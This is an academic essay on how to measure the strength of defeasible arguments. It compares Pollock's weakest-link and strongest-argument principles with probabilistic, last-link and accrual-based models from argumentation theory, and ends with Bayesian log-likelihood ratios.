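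Pollock then extends the principle to defeasible arguments. Suppose P is a defeasible reason for Q. One can assume P for the sake of argument, infer Q, and conclude that *if* P, then Q. This conclusion doesn't depend on any premise, so its justification can come only from the strength of the reason. One can rewrite any defeasible argument by replacing its defeasible steps with conditionals like this, so that only deductive steps remain. In the knife example, "if the shop owner says he sold it, he did" becomes a premise with a strength of 0.7. The deductive version of the principle then applies to the whole argument, so the case for the general principle depends on the deductive version being correct.

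### How much certainty a deduction can lose

Deduction is less safe than it looks, because the uncertainties of the premises can add up. If a claim's uncertainty is defined as 1 minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes proved this in 1966, and it became a central result in Ernest Adams's probability logic.

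With two premises at 0.99 each, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.98. With ten, it has a probability of at least 0.90. With 100, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the theorem's lower bound is 0. The bound cannot be improved in general, because if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's probability equal to the bound.

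Most everyday arguments have only a few premises, so a conclusion deduced from near-certain premises will be at most slightly less probable than they are. We would therefore expect people to trust deduction even if justification worked like probability. The two views differ noticeably only for long arguments, which is why the engineer example matters so much to Pollock's case.

But the engineer does not need all 100 measurements to be right. Kyburg, in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, points out that a measured distance has a margin of error, and that one can calculate the probability that the true distance lies outside it. Suppose the girder's length is the sum of 100 distances, the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, and each measurement has a 0.99 chance of being within 2.6 millimetres of the truth. The chance that all of them are within this margin is only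 0.37. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total has a 0.99 chance of being within 26 millimetres. An engineer who allows for an error of that size can be very confident about the girder while thinking that at least one measurement is probably outside its margin.

The engineer's confidence is not evidence against treating justification as probability. If all 100 measurements were within their margins, it would follow only that the total is off by at most 260 millimetres. The narrower margin of 26 millimetres depends on the probability that errors partly cancel, and the total can be far more likely to fall within that margin than all 100 measurements are to fall within theirs.

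In other cases, the conclusion is the conjunction of the premises. Suppose the bridge needs 100 bolts, and each has an independent 0.99 chance of fitting. By the weakest link principle, the engineer is as justified in believing that all of them will fit as in believing that any particular one will. But on average one of the 100 won't fit, so the engineer has good reason to order spares.

### An author who admits to mistakes

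The preface paradox raises the same difficulty for beliefs in general. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) recalls that the paradox began in 1964, when, as a graduate student, Makinson noticed that a mathematics textbook's author took responsibility in the preface for the errors that surely remained. The author believed every statement in the book and also that at least one of them was false. These beliefs cannot all be true, but the author seems reasonable.

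Suppose a book makes 100 claims and its author is justified in believing each to degree 0.99. By the weakest link principle, the author is also justified to degree 0.99 in believing that the book contains no errors. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.99, the probability of at least one error is 0.63.

Henry Kyburg had already published a similar puzzle about a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. It seems reasonable to believe that each particular ticket will lose, but not that they all will. Kyburg concluded that one may accept two claims without accepting their conjunction, and called the habit of always conjoining them "conjunctivitis". Makinson would keep conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which people may use if they track how much certainty they could lose.

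Pollock (1986), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, rejects Kyburg's solution because it would leave deduction without any significant role in arriving at warranted beliefs. Pollock's treatment of the lottery relies on the weakest link principle, that an argument is as strong as its weakest link. For any ticket, one can argue that it will win because some ticket must win and all the others will lose. The weakest link in this argument is the reason for thinking that any one of the others will lose, which is exactly as strong as the reason for thinking that this ticket will lose. The two therefore cancel out, and nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose.

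The same reasoning seems to leave the book's author unjustified in believing any of its claims. Pollock tries to avoid this by comparing the paradox to the gambler's fallacy. Getting six heads in a row is very unlikely, but someone who has already seen five cannot infer that the next toss will be tails, because the chance of a sixth head is still one half. Similarly, the probability that the book contains an error is 0.63 before one assumes anything about particular claims, but it falls to 0.01 once one assumes that 99 of them are true, which is no reason to reject the remaining claim.

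This protects each claim from the argument against it, but only by assuming 99 claims at once. Their joint probability is about 0.37, and Kyburg questioned whether anyone is justified in accepting them all together.

The principle can make a bad argument strong, as Pollock's example of a biased lottery shows. Ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and each of nine other tickets has a chance of about one in nine. One can argue that ticket 1 will win because the other nine will lose. Each of these nine reasons rests on a probability of about 0.89, so the principle makes the whole argument as strong as a single reason based on that probability, although its conclusion is almost certainly false. Pollock still reaches the right verdict, but only because a separate rule lets stronger arguments defeat weaker ones, and the reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose is even stronger.

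### Two objections to probability

In *Arguments and Their Strength* (2014), Verheij re-examines Pollock's reasons for rejecting probability. Verheij measures the strength of an argument by the probability of the conclusion given the premises, and accepts that one cannot always conjoin uncertain conclusions. If two witnesses accuse different people of a crime that only one person committed, each accusation has some support, but their conjunction has none.

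Verheij also gives a numerical counterexample. If some evidence supports a claim to degree 0.7, it supports the claim's negation to degree 0.3. The minimum would then give a strength of 0.3 to the contradiction that the claim is both true and false. This refutes taking the minimum of probabilities, but not Pollock's own theory, in which a probability counts as a reason only if it exceeds 0.5. Pollock could also say that the two accusations defeat each other before anyone conjoins them. As with the biased lottery, the rules of defeat have to remove conclusions that the minimum allows.

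The second objection, which Pollock presses in the posthumous paper, is that probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. If justification worked the same way, mathematicians would have been completely justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. Verheij replies that the theorem was always justified in a normative sense, but was actually justified only once it was proved. Verheij thereby concedes much of the objection, since Pollock wanted to measure how well the arguments a reasoner has actually constructed support a belief. But this doesn't support the weakest link principle in particular, because rules other than the minimum also differ from probability.

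### The case from fast computation

Pollock bases that final step on the limits of real reasoners. People don't consciously calculate how justified their beliefs are. A background process does it, and it has to keep up with their reasoning. To multiply degrees of justification correctly, the process would have to check whether two claims are independent, which they aren't if they are logically equivalent. But no procedure can recognize every logical equivalence in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and even in simpler logics the check can take too long. Pollock concludes that the degree of justification of "P and Q" is the lower of the degrees for P and Q.

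Conjunctions show why the minimum is a better choice than other quick formulas. Inferring "P and P" from P should leave the degree of justification unchanged. So if a conjunction's degree may depend only on the degrees of its two parts, any two claims with degree 0.7 should have a conjunction with degree 0.7. Suppose P has degree 0.7 and Q has degree 0.9. "P and Q" should then get at least 0.7, since Q has a higher degree than P. It also cannot get more than P alone, so it gets exactly 0.7.

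The weak point is the assumption that only the two numbers matter. This may be true of a fast process in the brain, but such a process can be useful without giving the right answer. Pollock denies that there is a right answer beyond the one the process computes, whereas Verheij sets computation aside to study what reasoners ought to conclude.

Adding up uncertainties, as in Adams's theorem, is as fast as taking the minimum. It gives "P and Q" a value of 0.6, the lowest probability the conjunction could have, while the minimum gives the highest. Adding gives too low a value when the claims overlap, and would reduce "P and P" to 0.4. When the claims are independent, the minimum is too high, and the error grows with every premise.

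Pollock also allows an exception, in which a conclusion can be better justified than its weakest premise. Someone who infers that all swans are white from many observed swans has a better argument with more observations, even if a few are only weakly justified. A swan seen in fog may add a little support, but the weakest link principle would make the whole argument only as strong as that one observation.

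### Going by the last link

Researchers in structured argumentation, a branch of computer science, build arguments from premises and rules and work out which arguments defeat which. Often they only need to know which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) lists the weakest link principle among the most popular ways to decide this, along with the *last-link* principle, which compares only the final defeasible rules of the two arguments.

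Pardo and colleagues use a standard example in which the principles disagree. A man who loves fitness was born in Scotland. Does he like whisky? Higher numbers mark stronger rules:

- People born in Scotland are normally Scottish (1).
- Scottish people normally like whisky (3).
- People who love fitness normally don't like whisky (2).

The argument that he likes whisky uses the first two rules, so its weakest link has a strength of 1 and its last link has a strength of 3. The opposing argument uses only the third rule, so its strength is 2 by either measure. By the weakest link principle he probably doesn't like whisky, and by the last link principle he does.

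The weakest link gives the more sensible answer, because any doubt about whether he is Scottish is also a doubt about whether he likes whisky. Pardo and colleagues compare this with an example that has the same structure, about a professor who snores in a library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour (1), the library may refuse access to people who misbehave (3), and it may not refuse access to professors (2). Many people prefer the last link here, because the conflict is between two rules about access, and how firmly snoring counts as misbehaviour seems irrelevant to which rule takes priority. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor have defended the last-link principle for legal reasoning.

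That defence is plausible only if the facts are settled. If nobody is sure that the professor was the one snoring, that doubt should weaken the argument, however strong the rule about misbehaviour is. Jurors mostly argue about facts, so the last-link principle suits them less than it suits judges deciding which of two rules prevails.

### Refining the comparison

When arguments have several uncertain parts, comparing them means comparing sets of rules. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) offers an "elitist" and a "democratic" version of both the weakest-link and last-link principles. On the elitist version, a set of rules with strengths 1 and 5 loses to a set with strengths 3 and 4, because its weakest rule is weaker than both rules in the other set. On the democratic version it wins, because its strongest rule is stronger than both. Only the elitist version matches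 the ordinary idea of a weakest link. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) applies both principles to conflicts between norms of different rank.

Conflicting arguments can share a weak link. Suppose a shaky report (strength 1) places the defendant at a party. If he was there, one rule suggests that he left early (3) and another that he left late (2). Both arguments have a strength of 1, so they tie under the ordinary principle. The shaky report is no reason to prefer either conclusion to the other. *Disjoint* weakest link, a variant that Pardo and colleagues trace to earlier work by Young and others, ignores shared rules and compares only the rest. The conclusion that he left early then wins by 3 to 2.

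Even this variant can produce odd results. Nair's John and Bill avoid each other's parties. Suppose there is a weak rumour (1) that John is coming this week and another (1) that Bill is. Under two stronger rules (2), if either comes, the other won't. The argument "John is coming, so Bill isn't" still depends on a rumour, so it has a strength of 1 and only ties with the rumour about Bill. Both versions of the weakest link principle therefore allow someone to believe both rumours. Pardo and colleagues compare this with prioritized default logic, a method that repeatedly applies the strongest rule available. Someone using that method who accepts that John is coming would then apply the stronger rule and conclude that Bill isn't.

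They also prove that no method of deciding which arguments attack which can match prioritized default logic in every case if it uses only the strengths of the rules in the two arguments being compared. The method must sometimes take other available arguments into account too.

Both weakest-link versions also fail credulous cumulativity, which requires that turning an accepted conclusion into an established fact must not overturn the other conclusions. In the whisky example, someone who uses the weakest link accepts that the man is Scottish and doesn't like whisky. If it is then established that he is Scottish, the weak first rule drops out, the strength of the argument that he likes whisky rises from 1 to 3, and the verdict reverses. This reversal seems right for reasoning about facts, because confirming the weakest part of an argument ought to make the argument stronger.

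### Why it fails for separate reasons

In the five-reasons case, applying the principle to the reasons for P would give A, B, C and D a joint strength of 0.5. With 3.5 against P, the agent would believe not-P with strength 3.0. If the agent had never heard D, the reasons for P would have a joint strength of 2.0, and the agent would believe not-P with strength 1.5. Hearing D, a reason for P, would therefore double the agent's confidence that P is false. Averaging has the same defect in a milder form.

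The principle suits linked premises, because an argument needs all of them, but a weak convergent reason does not weaken the others. Some arguments contain both kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one in abstract form, which a jury example can illustrate. Suppose the prosecution has to show that the defendant was in town, which has a probability of 10/11, and that at least one of two witnesses is right, when each has a probability of 9/11 of being right. The plain version of Adams's theorem adds up the three uncertainties and guarantees the conclusion a probability of at least 6/11. A refined version halves the uncertainty of each witness's statement, because the argument survives the loss of either one, and this raises the guaranteed minimum to 8/11.

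If the three claims are independent, the actual probability is about 0.88, higher than the 0.82 (9/11) of the weakest premise. Even Reid's cautious maxim fails here, because the two witnesses are not links in one chain. One can split the case into two chains, each with one witness and the claim that the defendant was in town. The weakest link principle gives each chain a strength of 0.82, but it doesn't determine how strongly the two chains together support the conclusion.

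## Whether a second argument strengthens a conclusion

Pollock holds that a second argument of equal strength does not strengthen a belief. Under the strongest-argument rule, two chains of argument with a strength of 0.82 each support a conclusion no better than one of them does alone. Most people would say that the two together give more support, but Pollock's view is less strange than it sounds, because he has another explanation of why two witnesses are usually better than one.

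### Two reports as one new reason

If Brown tells you that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, you have a reason to believe it, because what people assert is usually true. If Smith then tells you the same, what matters is how likely a claim is to be true when two people assert it. You cannot calculate this from how likely a claim is to be true when one person asserts it. It is higher in a community where people speak independently, and lower in one where they back each other up mainly when they are lying. In the second community, a claim might be true nine times in ten when one person asserts it but only three times in ten when two do.

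Pollock therefore treats two matching reports as one new reason with a strength of its own. In an example from the 2010 paper, Carlos comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, and then Susan comes in and says so too. Pollock counts three arguments for rain: one from Carlos's word, one from Susan's, and one from the fact that they both said it. The third rests on a higher probability than the others, so you become more confident even if you go only by the strongest argument.

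Pollock also gives an example in which two arguments together are weaker than either alone. Bill and Stew are each reliable alone, but when they jointly report something surprising, such as rain in Tucson in June, they are probably playing a joke. The strongest-argument rule seems to fail here, since Bill's word alone would be a better reason than the joint report. Pollock's theory solves the problem because an argument from a general probability is undercut if you know something more specific about the case that changes the probability. Here, knowing how often Bill and Stew are right *together* undercuts the separate arguments from Bill's word and from Stew's.

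But the strongest-argument rule then matters only when you don't know the joint probability. If you know it and it differs from the separate probabilities, the separate arguments no longer count and only one argument remains.

### Two tests that nobody has studied together

Pollock discusses a case in which the joint probability is unknown. Herman has symptoms that make it 60 per cent likely that he is lactose intolerant. For people with these symptoms, a positive result on one test raises the probability to 70 per cent, and a positive result on a second test raises it to 75 per cent. Nobody has studied people who test positive on both. Pollock acknowledges that most people would regard two positive results as better evidence than one, but argues that they have no reason to expect the joint probability to be higher.

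The joint probability can't be determined from these numbers alone. If the two tests err independently, it is about 0.82. If everyone who tests positive on the second test also tests positive on the first, the first result adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.75. But relying on the better test alone amounts to guessing that the tests overlap in some such way, which is not especially plausible without any sign that they do.

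Pollock also objects to accrual on computational grounds. Repeating an argument or trivially rewording it, for example by deriving P from "Q and P" instead of "P and Q", does not make it stronger. A rule that lets arguments accrue would therefore have to check whether two arguments are really different, but no procedure can detect every logical equivalence. Multiplying the probabilities of conjoined claims runs into the same obstacle. Pollock concludes that a reasoner should use only the best argument.

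That doesn't follow, because a reasoner could presume that two arguments are separate until they discover a connection. Pollock's own theory treats perception and testimony this way, as trustworthy until there is reason to doubt them. This reasoner would sometimes count one argument twice. A reasoner who uses only the best argument avoids that mistake, but ignores the support the other argument adds when the two are separate.

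Pollock could answer that taking the maximum can't be a mistake, because he recognizes no right answer beyond the one that the reasoner's background process computes. But Spohn finds no independent standard in the theory, and without one, the fact that a process takes the maximum is no evidence that it should.

### Subtracting the other side

In earlier work, Pollock assumed that an argument either defeats its opponent or leaves it unharmed. Pollock gave this up because of biased lotteries. In the ten-ticket lottery, it is reasonable to conclude that ticket 1, with its one-in-a-million chance, will lose. In a much larger lottery, ticket 1 has the same chance, but every other ticket's chance falls from about one in nine to eleven in a million. (Pollock gives this lottery 10,000 tickets, but it would need about 91,000 for the chances to add up to 1.)

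The reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose is as strong as before. But the opposing argument is that all the other tickets will lose, and the probability of its weakest link has risen from 0.889 to 0.999989. The opposing argument is still the weaker of the two, but Pollock thinks that it now makes the conclusion that ticket 1 will lose noticeably less justified. He calls this kind of defeater a *diminisher*.

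To work out how much a diminisher takes away, Pollock considers a function *J*(*x*, *y*), which gives the degree of justification of a conclusion when the argument for it has strength *x* and the argument against it has strength *y*. Three conditions determine the function:

1. *J*(*x*, 0) = *x*. A conclusion without opposition keeps its full strength.
2. *J*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if *y* is at least as great as *x*.
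3. *J*(*x* + *e*, *y* + *e*) = *J*(*x*, *y*) for any *e* of at least 0. Strengthening both sides by the same amount changes nothing.

If *y* is at least as great as *x*, then *J*(*x*, *y*) is 0 by the second condition. Otherwise, we can subtract *y* from both values by the third condition, which leaves *J*(*x* − *y*, 0), and this equals *x* − *y* by the first condition. The function must therefore be subtraction with a floor at zero.

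In the five-reasons case, the strongest reason for P has a strength of 2.0 and the only reason against it has a strength of 3.5. P therefore has a strength of 0 and not-P has a strength of 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5. Adding the reasons would instead support P with a strength of 3.0.

The lotteries are evidence that a stronger opponent should take more away, but they don't support the third condition specifically. For example, the formula *x* − *y*²/*x* (or 0 if *y* ≥ *x*) meets the first two conditions and also falls as *y* grows. It would give not-P a strength of about 2.36.

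Pollock also has to say what the numbers measure. Subtracting probabilities would give 0.999999 − 0.888889 = 0.11 in the ten-ticket lottery, which is far too low for a conclusion that is nearly certain. He therefore converts a probability *r* into a strength by taking the logarithm of the odds:

strength = log(*r* / (1 − *r*))

With logarithms to base 10, the conclusion that ticket 1 will lose gets 6.00 − 0.90 = 5.10 in the small lottery, which corresponds to a probability of 0.999992. In the large lottery it gets 6.00 − 4.96 = 1.04, which corresponds to 0.917. Pollock considers this too low to conclude that the ticket will lose.

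I'd expect few gamblers to agree.

Ticket 1 still has only a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so anyone who knows the chances should be as sure as before that it will lose. The opposing argument looks strong only because, under the weakest link principle, combining some 91,000 uncertain premises does not weaken it.

The scale also makes it harder to see why Pollock refuses to add. Suppose two witnesses are each right nine times in ten, err independently, and both make a claim that was as likely to be true as false beforehand. Each report has a strength of 0.95. The sum is 1.91, which corresponds to a probability of 0.988, the same figure that probability theory gives. So Pollock measures strength on a scale on which independent evidence adds up, but except in one special case he only subtracts on it. In the five-reasons case, if the weights are on this scale, the strongest-argument rule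 gives not-P a probability of about 0.97, while addition gives P a probability of 0.999.

Pollock's objection to adding also applies to subtracting. In an example from the 2010 paper, Jones is a professional forecaster who is right 90 per cent of the time, and Smith, who relies on an aching bunion, is right 80 per cent of the time. Today Jones predicts rain and Smith predicts none. Subtracting their strengths gives rain a probability of 0.69. But if Jones is wrong only on days when Smith is wrong too, Jones is right whenever they disagree. If they are never wrong on the same day, they disagree on 30 days out of 100, and Jones is right on 20 of those, or two-thirds. How far to trust Jones when they disagree depends on how their errors are related, just as it does when two people agree, so it can't be calculated from 0.9 and 0.8 alone.

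### Two defeaters at once

The special case concerns opposing arguments of different kinds. In Pollock's example, an insurer wants to know how likely Helen is to have an accident this year. The probability is 3 per cent for female drivers and 10 per cent for reckless female drivers. The insurer is certain that Helen is female and fairly confident that she is reckless. The right answer seems to be 10 per cent, since it is based on more of what the insurer knows. But the argument for 3 per cent is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the less certain premise. Suppose the argument for 3 per cent has a strength of 5 and the argument for 10 per cent has a strength of 4.

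Helen's recklessness supports a figure of 10 per cent instead of 3 per cent, which is a rebutting defeater. It also shows that the figure for women in general is a poor guide to Helen, which is an undercutting defeater. Each defeater has a strength of 4, so neither alone can defeat the argument for 3 per cent, which has a strength of 5. Pollock therefore applies them in sequence. The undercutter reduces the argument for 3 per cent from 5 to 1, and the argument for 10 per cent, with its strength of 4, then defeats it. He calls this *collaborative defeat*.

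This is much more limited than accrual. Ten rebutters together are still no stronger than the strongest of them, and Pollock adds at most two numbers, roughly the strengths of the strongest undercutter and the strongest rebutter. It still fits poorly with the rest of the theory, because the single premise that Helen is reckless counts twice, while two strangers' independent reports of the same thing are not added together. The argument for 10 per cent would win even if the evidence of recklessness had a strength of only 2.6, because the undercutter would reduce the opposing argument to 2.4.

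### Groups of arguments

Verheij (1999), in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, argues against Pollock that arguments accrue. Suppose John has robbed someone, which is a reason to punish him, but the judge decides not to because he is a first offender. The judge would decide the same way if John had injured someone instead. But if John has both robbed and injured someone, the judge may punish him even though he is a first offender.

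Verheij represents this with *compound defeat*, in which a group of arguments can defeat another group. The user of the system specifies that John's clean record defeats each argument for punishment on its own, and that the two arguments together defeat his clean record. Neither statement follows from the other, and the user doesn't have to assign any numbers. *Joint Attacks and Accrual in Argumentation Frameworks*, by Bikakis, Cohen and colleagues, discusses accrual and the related idea of a joint attack, in which several arguments together attack another.

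Compound defeat grew out of Reason-Based Logic, a system that Verheij developed with Jaap Hage. In this logic, rules produce reasons for and against a conclusion, and the user states which set of reasons outweighs which.

John's case is a weak objection to Pollock because it concerns what the judge should *do*, and Pollock allows reasons for action to accumulate. A counterexample would have to be about belief, as Herman's tests are.

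Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005) proposes three principles for any model of accrual. The first is that a combination of reasons is sometimes weaker than the reasons in it. Rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but some runners mind the two together less than either alone, and others like the combination so much that it becomes a reason to go. Prakken's other example, taken from Pollock, is a community of people who confirm each other's lies. As with the film and the restaurant, the strengths of the individual reasons don't determine the strength of the combination.

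The second principle is that a combination of reasons replaces the individual reasons in it. Suppose that, for one runner, rain and heat each have a strength of 3 against jogging, but together have a strength of only 1. She hasn't run for two days, which is a reason of strength 2 to go. On a hot and rainy day she should go, since 2 is more than 1. If rain still counted separately, its strength of 3 would outweigh the 2, and she would wrongly stay home. Adding the strengths or using only the strongest argument gives the same wrong result.

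The third principle excludes flawed reasons from the combination. Suppose the runner thought it was raining because the window was wet, but the water came from someone cooking. Heat is then the only reason against jogging and has its full strength of 3, so the case against jogging is stronger than it was with both reasons, and she should stay at home.

### The unreliable witness

A programmer can satisfy these principles by writing a rule for every combination by hand. For example, the programmer can add a rule that heat and rain together are a reason to go jogging, and make it suspend the separate rules for heat and for rain. Pollock treats testimony this way. The number of rules grows quickly, since even the four reasons for P in the five-reasons case form 15 combinations. Prakken doesn't consider this a serious drawback, because a program could generate the rules, and somebody has to determine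 the strength of each combination on any approach.

His main objection is about flawed reasons. Suppose Andy and Bob both testify to the same thing. The program has one rule for single witnesses and another for pairs, and the rule for pairs suspends the rule for single witnesses. Then it turns out that Bob is unreliable. An exception to the single-witness rule, the obvious way to record this, has no effect because that rule is already suspended, so Bob's testimony still counts as half of the pair. The programmer has to repeat the exception for every group of two or more witnesses that includes Bob, and with ten witnesses there are 511 of these. In real trials, people simply argue about whether Bob is reliable and ignore his testimony if he isn't.

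Prakken treats accrual as a step of inference. Each testimony first leads to a labelled conclusion, such as "P, according to Andy" or "P, according to Bob". An accrual rule then derives P from any set of these labelled conclusions, but each set blocks the use of the smaller sets within it. If Bob is unreliable, "P, according to Bob" fails, and so does every set that contains it. The rule can then derive P from Andy's testimony alone.

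The labels also solve another problem. Emily's testimony against P may be stronger than Andy's and stronger than Bob's, but weaker than both together. If it could defeat them one at a time, there would be nothing left to combine. But Emily contradicts only P itself, not "P, according to Andy", so her testimony must be weighed against the combination. The method doesn't determine how strong the combination is, so the user must supply that.

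### Weighing functions

Gordon and Walton (2016), in *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, combine reasons inside a single argument. In their program, Carneades, every argument follows a scheme, or general pattern, and each scheme has a *weighing function* that gives the argument a weight between 0 and 1. The weight can depend on the other arguments and on which statements the program has accepted so far. An argument that has been successfully undercut always has weight 0.

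Suppose someone recommends a Volvo on the basis of its type, price, safety and speed. The weighing function scores each property, multiplies each score by the property's importance, and adds up the results. It uses the properties the car turns out to have, which may differ from those in the premises. If the car's safety is medium according to a premise but turns out to be high, the premise is false but the argument becomes stronger.

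The program can weigh an argument even if it has rejected some of the premises, as long as none is undecided. A single argument can therefore list all the potential reasons for its conclusion, which avoids a separate argument for every combination. A suitable function could also make heat and rain together a weaker reason than either alone. Gordon and Walton conjecture that their model satisfies Prakken's three principles but don't prove it.

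Walton and Gordon designed this version for cases like one that Sextus Empiricus attributes to the ancient philosopher Carneades (*Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic*, 2017). A man sees a coil in a dark room and fears that it is a snake. It doesn't move, which suggests a rope, but snakes can be stiff with cold. He prods it with a stick, and when it still doesn't move, he becomes more confident that it is a rope.

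Carneades, however, need not combine separate arguments. Under Gordon and Walton's "preponderance of the evidence" standard, a position wins if one of its arguments outweighs every argument for every rival position. Yu and van der Torre, in *The A-BDI Metamodel for Human-Level AI*, describe three other standards from Carneades, all of which require at least one defensible argument for a claim. The first requires nothing more, the second requires that argument to have priority over all defensible arguments against the claim, and the third requires that there be no defensible arguments against the claim. Under none of the four standards can two arguments win together if neither could win alone.

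The result in the five-reasons case therefore depends on how someone represents the reasons. If each reason is a separate argument, with weights scaled to fit between 0 and 1, not-P wins under the preponderance standard because E is the heaviest. If A, B, C and D are premises of one argument whose weighing function adds their weights, P wins.

### Comparing whole sets

The Carneades model labels statements as accepted or rejected in repeated passes until nothing changes. In the version that Gordon (2018) presented, starting a pass with more statements settled was supposed never to undo any of that pass's results. *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken 2019) gives a counterexample with one argument for P and a weaker one for not-P. Carneades accepts P if nothing is settled at the start, but if it has already accepted not-P, it keeps not-P and rejects P. Without the guarantee,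 the model may have no unique set of conclusions for a cautious reasoner to accept.

Prakken's new model keeps the arguments separate, collects all the surviving arguments for a conclusion in an *accrual set*, and then compares the sets for and against. Prakken illustrates this with a Dutch proposal for minimum sentences for repeat offenders. Supporters argued that it would reduce crime, meet a public demand for harsher sentences and underline society's norms. Opponents argued that it would harm relations between judges and the legislature and force judges to be harsh in less serious cases. Suppose critics refute the claims that crime would fall and that meeting the public demand is good. If larger sets are stronger, which Prakken assumes only for illustration, the proposal wins by three arguments to two before these refutations and loses by two to one after them.

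The new model also corrects an error in the old one. Albert testifies that he saw a suspect in Amsterdam's Vondelpark at nine in the morning, and Bill testifies that he saw the same suspect at Central Station at half past ten. Each statement implies that the suspect was in Amsterdam that morning. In 2005, Prakken rejected the intuition that the two testimonies accrue, because a deductive argument already proves its conclusion. Prakken now accepts that they accrue, because the testimonies are uncertain even though the deductions from them are certain. Albert and Bill can therefore together outweigh a third witness, Cathy, who says that the suspect was not in Amsterdam.

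In this model, an undercutter succeeds whatever its strength, so Helen's case needs no collaborative defeat. Some reasons are also not weighed at all. The philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason *exclusionary* if it settles a question and excludes other reasons from consideration. A legal rule can work this way when its makers have already weighed the competing reasons, and weighing them again would count them twice. Reasons the makers didn't consider may still have to be weighed.

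*Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Prakken, 2026) examines whether simpler models, which record only which arguments support or defeat others, can reproduce the results of the 2019 model. They partly can for two arguments with the same conclusion. If one of the two defeats an opposing argument, a modeller can add that the other defeats it too without changing which arguments are acceptable. But an argument that defeats one of the two doesn't necessarily defeat the other. For example, an objection to Bob's reliability may not apply to Andy's.

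### What counts as one reason

Much of the dispute between Pollock and Verheij is about whether two reports supporting the same claim count as one argument or two. Both accept that two reports can support a claim better than one, and neither system derives the strength of a pair from the strengths of its members. Pollock describes the pair as a single argument from joint testimony. Verheij objects that combining separate arguments into one obscures what is going on. The choice matters to a programmer who has to deal with unreliable witnesses, but both philosophers could be equally confident that it is raining if they knew how reliable Carlos and Susan are together.

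Pollock disagrees substantively with Verheij and Prakken about what to do when nobody knows the joint strength. Pollock uses the strongest argument alone, while Verheij and Prakken leave the strength of the combination to the user. Prakken does mention a possible default from earlier work with Giovanni Sartor. If one set of reasons outweighs another, we may presume that it still does after gaining further reasons, or after the other side loses some. But the strongest-argument rule also satisfies this default, since a new reason never lowers the maximum. The default doesn't settle the main point at issue, which is whether two reasons that would each lose alone can win together.

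A simulation of debate needs a rule for calculating the strength of combined reasons. With 500 reasons, as in Singer and colleagues' model, there are far too many combinations for a user to assign each one a strength. The strongest-argument rule is accurate if the weaker reasons mostly repeat the strongest one, and addition is accurate if each reason contributes something of its own.

If A, B and C in the five-reasons case are newspapers repeating one witness, the two rules nearly agree once the repetition is removed. Not-P wins by 1.5 if only the strongest reason counts and by 1.0 if D is added. If A, B and C are three witnesses who saw the defendant independently, the rules give opposite verdicts, and Pollock's verdict against P is hard to defend without evidence that the three together are no more reliable than one.

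## Reasons as evidence: when degrees of belief add up

Probability theory treats a reason for belief as a piece of evidence, and the reason's strength is how much it should change someone's confidence in a claim. On one standard measure, these strengths add up under an exact condition, which three independent witnesses meet but three newspapers repeating one witness do not.

### From a reason to a change in confidence

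Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a degree of belief after learning something new. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. If Pr(E | H) stands for the probability of the evidence E on the condition that the claim H is true, then

odds of H after learning E = odds of H before × Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not-H)

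The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a juror starts by thinking that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the odds of guilt are 1. The juror also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the shop owner would report selling the defendant the knife if the defendant is guilty, and a 10 per cent chance if the defendant is innocent. The likelihood ratio is then 6. After the shop owner testifies to the sale, the odds of guilt are 6 and its probability is 6/7, or about 0.86.

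Nair mostly measures strength by the logarithm of this ratio, the *log-likelihood ratio*:

*l*(H, E) = ln [Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not-H)]

The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, and a different base would only change the unit. The shop owner's testimony has a strength of ln 6, or about 1.8. Evidence against H has a negative strength, and evidence that is equally likely whether or not H is true has a strength of 0. If a forecaster predicts rain as often before dry days as before wet ones, the forecast is no reason to expect rain. If the forecaster is twice as likely to predict rain before a wet day as before a dry one, the forecast has a strength of about 0.7, and if ten times as likely, about 2.3.

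The measure also identifies irrelevant objections. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, imagine someone who denies that a book is in the library because the moon is made of cheese. A diagram of who attacks whose claim would include this as a counterargument, but the objection's log-likelihood ratio is 0 because what the moon is made of has no bearing on where the book is.

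### Why independent evidence adds up

By definition, the joint strength of two pieces of evidence is

*l*(H, E₁ & E₂) = ln [Pr(E₁ & E₂ | H) / Pr(E₁ & E₂ | not-H)]

The probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Splitting the top and bottom of the fraction in this way gives a formula that always holds:

*l*(H, E₁ & E₂) = ln [Pr(E₁ | H) / Pr(E₁ | not-H)] + ln [Pr(E₂ | H & E₁) / Pr(E₂ | not-H & E₁)]

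The first term is the strength of E₁. The second is the strength that E₂ has for someone who already knows E₁.

Now suppose that E₁ and E₂ are *conditionally independent*: once the truth or falsity of H is fixed, learning E₁ does not change the probability of E₂. Then Pr(E₂ | H & E₁) equals Pr(E₂ | H), and the same goes for not-H. The second term becomes the ordinary strength of E₂, and the two strengths add:

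*l*(H, E₁ & E₂) = *l*(H, E₁) + *l*(H, E₂)

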